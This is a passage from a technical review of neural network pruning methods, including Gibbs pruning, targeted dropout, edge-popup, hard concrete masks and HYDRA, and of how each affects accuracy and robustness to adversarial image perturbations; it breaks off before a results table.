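Training raises $\beta$ from 0.7 to 10,000 over the first 128 of 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and draws a new mask at every step. Real weights are much smaller than those in the table, so at first every keep probability is close to 0.5. The network first learns to work with connections missing at random and later adapts to one particular mask. Keep probabilities approach 0 or 1 early for connections far from the cutoff and stay near 0.5 longer for those close to it.

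Even $\beta = 10{,}000$ leaves some randomness when the weights are tiny. If the cutoff is below about 0.015, a weight of exactly zero still has more than a 1% chance of surviving. This may be why Labach and Valaee had to raise the final $\beta$ to a million in some of their longest training runs.

Gibbs pruning removed 90% of the weights in nearly all layers of two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 87.5% for ResNet-20 and from 92.2% to 89.8% for the larger ResNet-56. Training ResNet-20 from scratch with a random mask of the same sparsity gave 83.2%. Keeping the Gibbs mask but restarting from new random weights gave 83.4%, so the mask helped little without the weights trained alongside it.

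### Targeted dropout

Targeted dropout has two parameters, the targeted fraction $\gamma$ and the drop rate $\alpha$. At each training step it ranks the weights coming into each unit by magnitude, marks the smallest fraction $\gamma$ as candidates and drops each candidate with probability $\alpha$. Candidates therefore have keep probability $1-\alpha$ and all other weights have keep probability 1, which gives an expected density of $1-\gamma\alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, about a third of the weights are active at any step. When $\alpha = 1$, every candidate is dropped, which is the same as magnitude pruning at sparsity $\gamma$.

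The random drops prepare the network for pruning. If the network relies on a small weight, the loss rises whenever that weight is dropped. Training then either shifts the weight's function to the protected weights or enlarges the weight until it is no longer a candidate for dropping. In a small test network, Gomez and colleagues found that targeted dropout reduced the estimated change in loss due to pruning from 0.121 to 0.015.

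Gomez and colleagues pruned ResNet-32 to 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 93.71% to 14.63% after ordinary training, but only from 92.53% to 92.48% after targeted dropout with the settings above. The targeted fraction has to match the intended sparsity. With $\gamma = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.66$, accuracy was 91.86% at 80% sparsity but 67.58% at 90%. A variant that gradually raises both parameters during training reached 87.03% accuracy at 99% sparsity. They use "robust" to mean robust to pruning, and did not test the networks under attack.

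### Stochastic pruning with weight noise

Gibbs pruning and targeted dropout use randomness during training, whereas *Stochastic Pruning for Neural Networks* (Avendaño Muñoz, Cohen and Omidvar, 2025) applies it once, to a trained network. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, ranks the noisy weights over the whole network and removes the smallest. The remaining weights keep their noisy values.

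If the cut falls at magnitude $\tau$, a weight survives with probability

$$p_i \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|w_i| - \tau}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-|w_i| - \tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.005$, a weight of 0.012 survives with probability 0.66 and a weight of 0.005 with probability 0.16. At $\sigma = 0.001$ these become 0.98 and practically zero, and at $\sigma = 0$ only the ordinary magnitude cut remains.

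The noise helped most when pruning greatly reduced accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, median accuracy before fine-tuning was 80.9% with noise and 29.0% without it. At 60% sparsity, the noise was slightly harmful on average. Neither the noisy mask nor the noisy weights beat ordinary pruning on this network when used alone. Fine-tuning removed most of the advantage, leaving accuracy at 91.8% with noise and 89.6% without it. In the other five combinations of network and dataset, the gain after fine-tuning was at most 0.7 points.

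Better pruning rates for each layer achieved much of the same improvement. With LAMP and no noise, the same network at the same sparsity had 77.8% accuracy before fine-tuning and 92.8% after. Adding noise to LAMP raised accuracy before fine-tuning to 84.1% but lowered accuracy after fine-tuning to 91.9%. Avendaño Muñoz and colleagues also measured only clean accuracy, so none of the three probabilistic methods comes with evidence about its robustness to attacks.

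### Why the pretraining loss matters

Weight magnitudes reflect robustness only if the network was trained for it. In the linear example, a connection whose signal is weaker than $\epsilon$ helps on clean images and hurts under attack. Ordinary training gives this connection a larger weight, so magnitude pruning keeps it, whereas adversarial training shrinks the weight, so magnitude pruning removes it.

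This reasoning assumes that the pruned network keeps its trained weights. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept only the mask. They took magnitude masks from the early epochs of different kinds of training, reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained the sparse networks adversarially. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, masks from ordinary training led to robust accuracy of 25.83% at 90% sparsity and 24.77% at 95%, compared with 25.34% and 24.44% for masks from PGD training. These small differences don't suggest that a mask has to come from a robust network if adversarial training follows.

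### Robust Bird and Flying Bird

This result makes possible Robust Bird, a procedure that takes little compute. It trains a network in the ordinary way and computes the magnitude mask after every epoch. When the mask has almost stopped changing, the procedure fixes the mask, resets the weights and starts adversarial training.

Flying Bird lets the mask change during adversarial training. It starts from a random mask. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the smallest active weights and restores the same number of missing connections, choosing those with the largest gradients. Flying Bird+ can also change the sparsity. It prunes more when the gap between robust accuracy on training and validation images keeps growing, and restores more connections when the validation loss stops improving.

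The main aim was to reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks during adversarial training and then declines. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared the checkpoint that did best on validation images with the final one, using 20 steps of PGD:

| Method | Sparsity | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 51.10 | 43.61 | 7.49 |
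| Random pruning | 90% | 47.09 | 44.97 | 2.12 |
| Magnitude, one round | 80% | 50.16 | 45.02 | 5.14 |
| Magnitude, one round | 90% | 49.31 | 46.11 | 3.20 |
| Robust Bird | 80% | 50.18 | 46.10 | 4.08 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09 | 46.56 | 2.53 |
| Flying Bird | 80% | 51.62 | 46.37 | 5.25 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97 | 48.10 | 2.87 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% at start | 51.70 | 47.51 | 4.19 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% at start | 50.88 | 49.27 | 1.61 |

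Every sparse network lost less than the dense one between the two checkpoints. But the sparse networks' best checkpoints were only slightly better than the dense network's, or worse, and stopping the dense network's training at the right time also avoids most of the decline. Results under AutoAttack were similar. The dense network's score fell from 47.41% at the best checkpoint to 41.59% at the final one. At 80% sparsity, Robust Bird fell from 45.90% to 42.45%, Flying Bird from 47.55% to 43.57%, and Flying Bird+ from 47.06% to 44.09%. The benefit also varied by network. On VGG-16, an older image classifier, Robust Bird's drop on CIFAR-10 was 6.03 points, compared with 5.60 without pruning.

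These methods are no longer the strongest. In the survey by Piras and colleagues, HARP retained higher robust accuracy than Flying Bird at 99% sparsity.

### Does magnitude pruning make a network more robust?

Whether magnitude pruning makes an adversarially trained network more robust depends on the baseline. After one round of magnitude pruning to 90%, the network scores 2.5 points higher than the overfitted dense network but 1.8 points lower than that dense network at its best checkpoint. In both comparisons, the pruned network received adversarial training after pruning, so its robustness does not come from pruning alone.

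More recently, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) found that magnitude pruning neither helped nor hurt robustness much. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, they adversarially trained a small network on MNIST, removed the smallest weights globally and retrained it. Over five runs, accuracy under PGD averaged 91.17% without pruning, 92.32% at 60% sparsity and 89.59% at 80%, with standard deviations of about one point. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and 80% is a moderate sparsity. In the survey by Piras and colleagues, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept about 30% robust accuracy after magnitude pruning to 99% sparsity with equal layer rates, far below an unpruned network.

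The argument that pruning makes normally trained networks more robust rests mainly on sensitivity. Removing weights lowers a standard upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses a bound of this kind for networks that choose actions in reinforcement learning. However, lowering the bound does not guarantee lower sensitivity. Suppose two units pass on the same signal and a third subtracts one from the other, so its output is always zero. If pruning removes one of the third unit's two incoming connections, the bound falls, but the output now changes with the input. Stability is also not enough for robust accuracy, because a network with every weight removed is unaffected by any attack but gives the same answer to every image.

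Experiments disagree on how pruning affects robustness. Dangarikar and Merkel describe one earlier study in which heavy magnitude pruning preserved clean accuracy but substantially reduced robustness, and another in which structured pruning made normally trained networks competitive with adversarially trained ones. They did not prune a normally trained network themselves. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) reports that pruning a sensor-data classifier at a rate of 0.5 lowered its clean accuracy without making it more resistant to the one specialised attack tested. Showing that pruning can replace adversarial training would require a test at least as strong as AutoAttack, and studies that use attacks made for a different network need the extra care described in the section on testing.

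*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the benefits found for structured pruning hold in general. It studies layers in which a few units carry most of the weight, so the others are easy to prune. Take a layer with four units and four inputs. If all 16 weights are 0.5, moving every input by $\epsilon$ changes each unit's weighted sum by at most $2\epsilon$. If one unit has four weights of 1 and all other weights are 0, the sum of squared weights is the same, but the largest change is $4\epsilon$. In the experiments, this concentration made networks easier to attack, even after adversarial training. The result concerns whole units and low-rank layers, so it is not direct evidence against removing scattered small weights.

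## Choosing connections by learned scores

Unlike magnitude pruning, score-based pruning gives each connection a score as well as a weight, and trains the scores by minimising a loss. The weights can stay fixed or be trained along with the scores.

There are two main ways to turn scores into a mask. Top-k methods keep the $k$ connections with the highest scores. Probabilistic methods pass each score through the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ to get the probability of keeping that connection, and minimise the average loss over random masks.

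### An example with three connections

Suppose a linear classifier has three connections and chooses the positive class when its weighted sum $z$ is above zero. It receives one input of the positive class, and pruning can keep only one connection.

| Connection | Weight | Input | Contribution to $z$ | Loss if kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| B | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
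| C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

The loss is the usual one for two classes, $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Magnitude pruning keeps A, which gives the highest loss of the three. Scores trained on this loss should favour B, and both families of methods select B, but in different ways.

### Edge-popup and the score gradient

The best-known top-k method is edge-popup, which Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, introduced. The input to unit $i$ is

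$$z_i = \sum_j h(s_{ij})\, w_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where $h(s_{ij})$ is 1 if the score is among the top $k$% in its layer and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent cannot train the scores through $h$ directly. A tiny change in a score almost never changes the ranking, so the true gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The straight-through estimator gets around this by treating $h$ as the identity when it computes gradients:

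$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, w_{ij}\, x_j.$$

The first factor is the loss gradient at the unit, and the rest is what the connection contributes, or would contribute if the mask included it. Removed connections therefore keep receiving updates and can return.

Suppose A, B and C start with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the learning rate is 1. The mask keeps A, so $z = 0.8$ and the loss gradient is −0.31. One step raises each score by 0.31 times the connection's contribution. The new scores are 0.748 for A, 0.772 for B and 0.610 for C, so the mask now keeps B instead of A.

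Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch, to a first approximation. If connection $b$ overtakes connection $a$ at the same unit, its score must have risen by more, so

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, w_{ib}\, x_b > -\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, w_{ia}\, x_a.$$

The swap changes $z_i$ by $w_{ib}x_b - w_{ia}x_a$. Multiplying this by the loss gradient gives the approximate change in loss, which is negative. In the example, the approximate drop is 0.124 and the actual drop is 0.108. The proof ignores momentum and assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed and that the change in $z_i$ is small. If several removed connections would each correct the same error, their scores rise together, and restoring them all at once can overcorrect it.

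In the original experiments, the weights kept their random starting values and only the scores changed. On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of the weights of a Wide ResNet-50 and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with slightly more weights. Ordinary training of the whole Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. In the 73.3% network, the weights within each layer differed only in sign, so magnitude pruning could not have ranked them. With normally distributed weights, accuracy was 67.95%. *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023) improves both edge-popup and Biprop, a related method for networks with binary weights.

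Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept. This limits what the result implies for pruning at 90% sparsity or more, where there are far fewer possible masks and the surviving weights usually need training.

### Movement pruning

When the weights train along with the scores, the same gradient has another interpretation. The product $\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} x_j$ is the gradient for the weight itself. If the weight and the score have the same learning rate, and the connection is active, one step of plain gradient descent changes them so that

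$$\Delta s_{ij} = w_{ij}\, \Delta w_{ij}.$$

The score rises when the weight moves away from zero and falls when it moves towards zero. Over many small steps, the score changes by about half the change in the squared weight. A weight that grows from 0.1 to 0.3 ends with a score of 0.04, while one that shrinks from 0.9 to 0.8 ends with −0.085. Magnitude pruning would keep the second weight, but movement pruning would keep the first.

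*Movement Pruning* (2020) developed this idea for language models that are pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on a specific task. It found that weights stay close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore largely determines a magnitude mask, even though some of the large weights may be useless for the new task. The hard version of movement pruning keeps a fixed share of the weights, those with the highest scores, while the soft version controls sparsity through the strength of a penalty. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes the accumulated movement as task-specific information. The scores therefore carry little information if the weights barely move, or move for reasons that have little to do with the final task.

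### Keep probabilities and the expected loss

Probabilistic methods draw each mask entry $m_i$ independently with keep probability $p_i = \sigma(s_i)$. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[L(w \odot m)\big] + \lambda \sum_i p_i.$$

The sum is the expected number of surviving connections, so keeping one more adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. Unlike a penalty on the size of the weights, this one does not shrink the weights that survive.

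The derivative with respect to one keep probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 0] + \lambda.$$

A connection's keep probability should rise if including the connection lowers the expected loss by more than $\lambda$. In the three-connection example, let every keep probability start at one third. Including A then lowers the expected loss by 0.22, B by 0.30 and C by 0.26. With $\lambda = 0.28$, only B's probability rises. As it approaches 1, including A or C lowers the expected loss even less, and the final mask keeps only B.

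Computing these differences exactly would require separate evaluations for every connection. REINFORCE avoids this by sampling whole masks and making the choices in low-loss masks more likely. But the loss depends on all the random choices in a mask, so it is weak evidence about any one of them, and the gradients are noisy. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) compared REINFORCE with the smooth masks described below for finding a few units in a language model that control whether a verb is singular or plural. At the same target sparsity, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours, used 6.0 units on average and succeeded in 87.6% of cases, while smooth masks took half an hour, used 4.3 units and succeeded in 92.3%. The noise should be a bigger problem when pruning a full network, because a mask over all its weights has many more entries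 than the mask over 1,300 units in this experiment.

### Gumbel-softmax and hard concrete masks

Smooth masks replace the random 0 or 1 with a random number between them, so that the loss has a useful gradient. Let $u$ be a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The Gumbel-softmax trick for a single connection, also known as the binary concrete distribution, gives

$$v_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + s_i}{\tau}\right).$$

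The formula keeps the random draw separate from the score, so ordinary backpropagation can compute how $v_i$ changes with $s_i$. At any temperature $\tau$, $v_i$ exceeds one half with probability exactly $\sigma(s_i)$.

Lowering the temperature pushes $v_i$ closer to 0 or 1. With a score of 1 and $u = 0.5$, $v_i$ is 0.731 at temperature 1 and 0.99995 at temperature 0.1, while its slope with respect to the score drops from 0.197 to 0.0005. A low temperature makes the masks in training resemble the final ones, but most draws then provide almost no gradient, and the few with $v_i$ near 0.5 can have slopes as large as 2.5. A high temperature gives smoother gradients, but they are computed for a network whose connections are only partly on.

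A Gumbel-softmax mask never contains an exact zero. Louizos and colleagues solve this with the hard concrete distribution, which stretches $v_i$ to an interval from $\gamma < 0$ to $\zeta > 1$ and clips whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$m_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ (\zeta - \gamma)\, v_i + \gamma)\big).$$

The probability that the connection is at least partly active also has a simple form, which replaces $p_i$ in the penalty:

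$$P(m_i \ne 0) = \sigma\!\left(s_i - \tau \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

With $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and a score of 0, the mask value is exactly 0 in 23% of draws, exactly 1 in another 23%, and between 0 and 1 in the remaining 54%. Training adjusts only the scores and weights. The parameters $\gamma$, $\zeta$ and $\tau$ are fixed and control the shape of the distribution (*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

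*Dynamic Probabilistic Pruning* (Gonzalez-Carabarin, Huijben and colleagues, 2021) draws random masks that always keep exactly $K$ connections. It adds noise of the form $-\log(-\log u)$ to every score and keeps the $K$ highest, which is a random version of top-k selection. For the gradient, it uses a softmax whose temperature falls from 5.0 to 0.5 during training.

### Fine-tuning a mask before fixing it

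Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021), in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, use random masks to improve an existing mask. They start from a trained network and a mask chosen by magnitude, at random or by SNIP, a criterion that multiplies each weight by its gradient. In one of their schemes, connections in the mask start with a high keep probability and the others with a low one. At 90% sparsity, values of 0.91 and 0.01 give an average keep probability of 0.1. Gumbel-softmax training then adjusts the probabilities and the weights together. They keep the connections with the highest probabilities and fine-tune the remaining network.

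They also analyse linear regression with fixed weights, where the effect of random masks is easy to calculate. For the squared loss with a factor of one half, the expected loss is

$$\frac12\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y - \sum_i p_i w_i x_i\Big)^2\Big] + \frac12 \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, w_i^2\, \mathbb{E}[x_i^2].$$

The first term is the loss of the average network, in which every weight is multiplied by its keep probability. The second term is the variance that the random masks add. Hayou and colleagues describe the second term as a data-dependent $L_1$ penalty, which grows in proportion to each keep probability and so pushes it towards zero. The push is stronger for connections with large weights and strong signals.

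This description is accurate only for small keep probabilities. The slope of the variance term is $\frac12(1-2p_i)\, w_i^2\, \mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$, but their derivation leaves out the $2p_i$. When $p_i$ is above one half, the slope changes sign and the term pushes the probability towards 1. Random masks therefore favour probabilities near 0 or 1, and the fit to the data determines which connections end up near each.

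In the experiments, this fine-tuning reduced test error for all three kinds of starting mask. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average, with the most noticeable gains at high sparsities such as 99%. Even random starting masks ended up comparable to the others. At 60% sparsity, the masks before and after fine-tuning shared about 93% of their connections, but at high sparsity the procedure practically chose a new mask. At 95%, magnitude masks shared only about 3% of their connections with their fine-tuned versions, less than the 5% that two unrelated masks would share by chance.

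Hayou and colleagues also tested robustness to weight errors. When they added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-20, the version pruned to 90% sparsity tended to lose less accuracy than the full network, and a fine-tuned mask did better than the magnitude mask it came from. They did not test adversarial inputs. The method takes at least as much computation as ordinary training, and all their tests used small image datasets.

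### A guarantee for the random network

Keep probabilities also make it possible to bound the error on new data. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network that draws a new mask for each prediction. It compares two distributions over networks: a prior $P$, chosen using only part of the training data, and a posterior $Q$, which may use all of it. Let $n$ be the number of examples that played no part in choosing the prior, and $\hat R(Q)$ the average error of the random network on them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error satisfies

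$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \min\Big\{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon\big(\varepsilon + 2\hat R(Q)\big)},\ \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}\Big\}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved $Q$ from $P$. Raising a keep probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.37 to it, while raising one from 0.01 to 0.9 adds 3.8. If $n$ is 30,000, the divergence is 300, the measured error is 2% and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound on the true error is about 5.3%.

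Hayou and colleagues train the keep probabilities and weights to minimise this bound directly, using a smooth loss in place of the error rate. Over a wide range of sparsities, the guaranteed error was within a few percentage points of the test error of ordinary SNIP pruning. However, their random networks consistently did worse than deterministic ones, and the guarantee does not apply to the single mask obtained by thresholding the probabilities. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

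### How score training fails

Poor initial scores can keep the mask from changing. If the scores of A, B and C start at their weights of 4, 3 and 1, edge-popup with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 81 steps to move B above A. Dividing all the initial scores by ten leaves the starting mask unchanged, but B then overtakes A after nine steps. The delay depends on the size of the initial gaps relative to the updates. HYDRA, which the next section covers, takes its initial scores from the trained weights.

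With a sigmoid, extreme scores cause a similar problem. A connection with a score of −6 has a keep probability of 0.0025, and the sigmoid's slope there is a hundredth of its slope where the probability is one half. Ramanujan and colleagues settled on a learning rate of 200 when they tested an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues, which samples masks from sigmoid probabilities. We can detect either problem by tracking how many mask entries change between epochs. If almost none change from the beginning, the initial scores have probably determined the mask.

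Keep probabilities can also get stuck near 0.5. When the weights are fixed and the draws are independent, the expected loss plus penalty is linear in each keep probability if the others are held constant. At least one optimal solution therefore consists entirely of zeros and ones, and a probability between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if keeping and removing the connection are equally good. Many probabilities near 0.5 thus suggest that training was too short or too noisy, or that several connections are interchangeable. A histogram of the probabilities reveals this, but the average density does not, because a layer whose keep probabilities are all 0.5 has the same average as one in which half are 0 and half are 1.

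Gonzalez-Carabarin and colleagues add an entropy penalty that favors giving nearly all the probability to a few connections. Such a penalty can concentrate the probability before the loss provides good evidence for which connections to keep, so it seems safer to increase it gradually.

The most direct failure is that accuracy drops when a fixed mask replaces the sampled ones. Suppose ten connections each contribute 1 to a unit and have keep probability 0.6. During training, the unit receives 6 on average. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all ten connections and raises the input to 10. If the keep probabilities are 0.4 instead, the same threshold removes all ten. Keeping a set number of connections prevents these extremes, but the other layers have still adapted to a set of connections that changed during training and is now fixed.

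For hard concrete masks, the result depends on the rule that converts them. Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and use

$$\hat m_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ (\zeta-\gamma)\,\sigma(s_i) + \gamma)\big).$$

van Baalen, Louizos and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Bits*, need a strict 0 or 1, so they remove a connection if its mask value is exactly zero with a probability of 0.34 or more. With the parameter values given earlier, a connection with a score of −1 is at least partly active in 55% of training draws. The first rule keeps it at 22% of its weight, and the second removes it. To measure the mismatch, we can compare the average accuracy over several sampled masks with the accuracy of the converted mask before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may hide the difference.

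### The argument for deterministic masks

In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (March 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues argued against sampling masks because sampled masks differ from the deployed mask, the noise slows training, and hard concrete values cannot exceed 1. Their method multiplies each component by $\max(0, s_i)$, which can be any non-negative number. To count the remaining components, it uses a separate smooth function that becomes steeper during training until it is almost a step function. An additional loss pushes this function's values towards 0 or 1.

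They tested the changes one at a time on two language models, removing 20% of the units they could prune. LLaMA-7B is an ordinary model, while DeepSeekMoE-16B sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. The figures are average accuracies on standard language tasks:

| Method | LLaMA-7B | DeepSeekMoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 65.96 | 62.28 |
| Sampled hard concrete | 59.95 | 61.58 |
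| Deterministic hard concrete | 61.74 | 61.65 |
| Deterministic, values above 1 allowed | 63.92 | 61.80 |
| Full method, trained to imitate the original model | 64.13 | 61.84 |

Switching to deterministic masks gained 1.79 points on LLaMA-7B but only 0.07 on DeepSeekMoE-16B. The deterministic version also added the loss that pushes values towards 0 or 1, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from removing the noise. Widening the range of mask values gained more on both models. A value above 1 strengthens a surviving component, much like the rescaling described earlier, and a method with random masks could allow it too. Huang and colleagues also pruned attention heads and channels with the model's weights fixed, so the result may not apply to single connections in a network that is still training.

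### The case for sampling

van Baalen and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet. Their method learns both which parts of a network to remove and how many bits to use for the rest. They identified two problems with deterministic masks. Once a mask value reaches zero, the clipping function is flat and the loss no longer provides a gradient, so the removed part cannot return. Sampling always leaves some chance that it is active. The other problem is that training can settle on values between 0 and 1, which lower the loss and the penalty at the same time but disappear when the final mask is rounded.

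With sampled masks, their ResNet-18 reached 69.36% accuracy using 1.93% of the original computation, measured in bit operations. Three runs with deterministic masks gave very different results:

| Computation left | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 0.24% | 56.81% |
| 0.48% | 54.61% | 60.18% |
| 24.09% | 6.74% | 68.03% |

The last run used over twelve times as much computation as the sampled version and was still less accurate. In the first and last runs, accuracy collapsed when rounding replaced the intermediate values, so deterministic masks can have the same kind of mismatch that Huang and colleagues attribute to sampling. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only slightly higher with sampled masks (93.23%) than with deterministic ones (92.82%). van Baalen and colleagues call the deterministic experiments preliminary.

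The method of Huang and colleagues addresses both problems by using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the flat region and the additional loss to discourage intermediate values. The 2020 results are therefore stronger evidence against simple deterministic masks than against this newer version. Conversely, the comparison on language models shows that sampling can reduce accuracy when only the mask is trained, but not that it does so in general.

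Edge-popup, a third approach, trains with masks that contain only zeros and ones and are not random, so the last training mask can be deployed without conversion. Its gradient is biased, however, because the straight-through estimator ignores the top-k selection. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that sampling is worse, because a large network almost never draws the same mask twice and its gradients become unstable. Their method clearly outperformed Zhou and colleagues' sampled masks on ImageNet, but that comparison used random weights. For a trained network that will run with one fixed mask, a reasonable choice is to start with top-k scores and try sampling if the mask stops changing too early.

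## Training the scores on attacked inputs

Scores trained on clean images show which connections matter for clean accuracy. To learn which ones matter under attack, we add the robust loss to the score objective. Let $M(s,k)$ be the mask that keeps the $k$ connections with the highest scores, which fixes the sparsity, and let $\beta$ be a number between 0 and 1. With the weights $w$ held constant, we look for the scores that solve

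$$\min_{s} \ \sum_i \Big[(1-\beta)\, L\big(w \odot M(s,k),\, x_i,\, y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(w \odot M(s,k),\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary score training, and at $\beta = 1$ the loss uses only attacked images. *S2AP* (2025) treats $\beta = 1$ as the common form of methods that prune for robustness with learned scores. Both terms use the correct label, unlike in TRADES. A later section adds penalties to this objective.

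### One training step

*Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the training step for $\beta = 1$. The step first builds the mask from the current scores. It then shifts each image in the batch by a random amount within $\epsilon$ and runs PGD against the pruned network. The loss on the attacked images gives a gradient for every score, and the optimiser updates the scores but not the weights. For $\beta$ below 1, the step also computes the loss on the clean images and adds the two gradients, scaling the clean one by $1-\beta$ and the attacked one by $\beta$.

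The straight-through estimator affects only the score gradient. The mask does not change during the attack, so PGD uses the true gradient of the pruned network with respect to the image.

The attack has to target the pruned network, because an image that fools the full network may not fool the pruned one. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) took several subnetworks of different densities from the same weights and found that attacks made for one were much weaker against the others. For the same reason, a method that samples its masks should draw the mask before it computes the attack.

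### The three connections under attack

Suppose an attacker can change each input to the earlier classifier, with connections A, B and C, by up to 0.3. All the weights are positive, so the worst attack lowers every input by 0.3, which lowers each connection's contribution by $0.3|w|$.

| Connection | Weight | Clean contribution | Contribution under attack | Loss under attack if kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
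| A | 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.913 |
| B | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

The robust loss favours C, whereas the clean loss favoured B and magnitude favoured A. Under attack, a network that keeps only A gives the wrong answer because A's signal of 0.2 is weaker than the attack limit. B and C both still give the right answer, but C does so by a larger margin.

If we weight the clean and attacked contributions by $1-\beta$ and $\beta$, the totals are $0.8 - 1.2\beta$ for A, $1.2 - 0.9\beta$ for B and $1.0 - 0.3\beta$ for C. B has the highest total up to $\beta = 1/3$, and C does above that. If we use the losses instead of the contributions, the switch happens at about $\beta = 0.25$, because the loss penalises small margins more heavily. The best connection therefore depends on $\beta$ even when the weights, the data and the attack limit stay the same.

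Choosing a mask for a deep network is much harder than in this linear example, where the worst attack is the same for every mask and we can write it down exactly. In a deep network, the worst attack changes with the mask, and PGD only approximates it. Connections in different layers also interact. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the best mask before fine-tuning may not be the best one afterwards.

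Even in this example, edge-popup does not settle on C. PGD changes only the inputs that affect the pruned network's output, so the inputs of removed connections stay clean and their scores grow as if there were no attack. With the earlier starting scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a learning rate of 1 and no random shift before the attack, the mask moves from A to B after one step and to C after two, then keeps switching between B and C. If each input also fed other active connections, the attack would lower all three inputs, and a single step would move the mask from A to C permanently. Most signals in a real network do feed many connections, which should reduce the problem.

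### HYDRA

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, applied this kind of score training to adversarially pretrained networks. They changed only the middle of the usual three stages, choosing the mask by minimising the robust loss instead of ranking the weights by magnitude. Fine-tuning then started from the pretrained values of the surviving weights.

The initial scores are proportional to the weights of each layer:

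$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}}}} \cdot \frac{w_i}{\max_j |w_j|},$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to each unit. In a layer with 600 inputs per unit and a largest weight of 0.5, a weight of −0.25 starts with a score of −0.05. HYDRA ranks the scores by absolute value, so its first mask is the magnitude mask, and training then looks for improvements.

The results depended on this starting point. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 95% sparsity, the proportional scores gave a robust accuracy of 48.7%, magnitude pruning gave 45.2%, and four kinds of random initial scores gave 42.1% to 42.5%. The size of the scores also mattered. Leaving out the square-root factor does not change the order of the scores within a layer, but at 99% sparsity it lowered robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 35.8% to 31.6%.

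For adversarial training, Sehwag and colleagues used VGG-16 and Wide ResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a limit of 8/255. They also used ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. On the two smaller datasets, the training attack had 10 PGD steps. The test attack had 50 steps and 10 random restarts. Both pruning methods removed the same fraction from every layer. The CIFAR-10 results after fine-tuning were:

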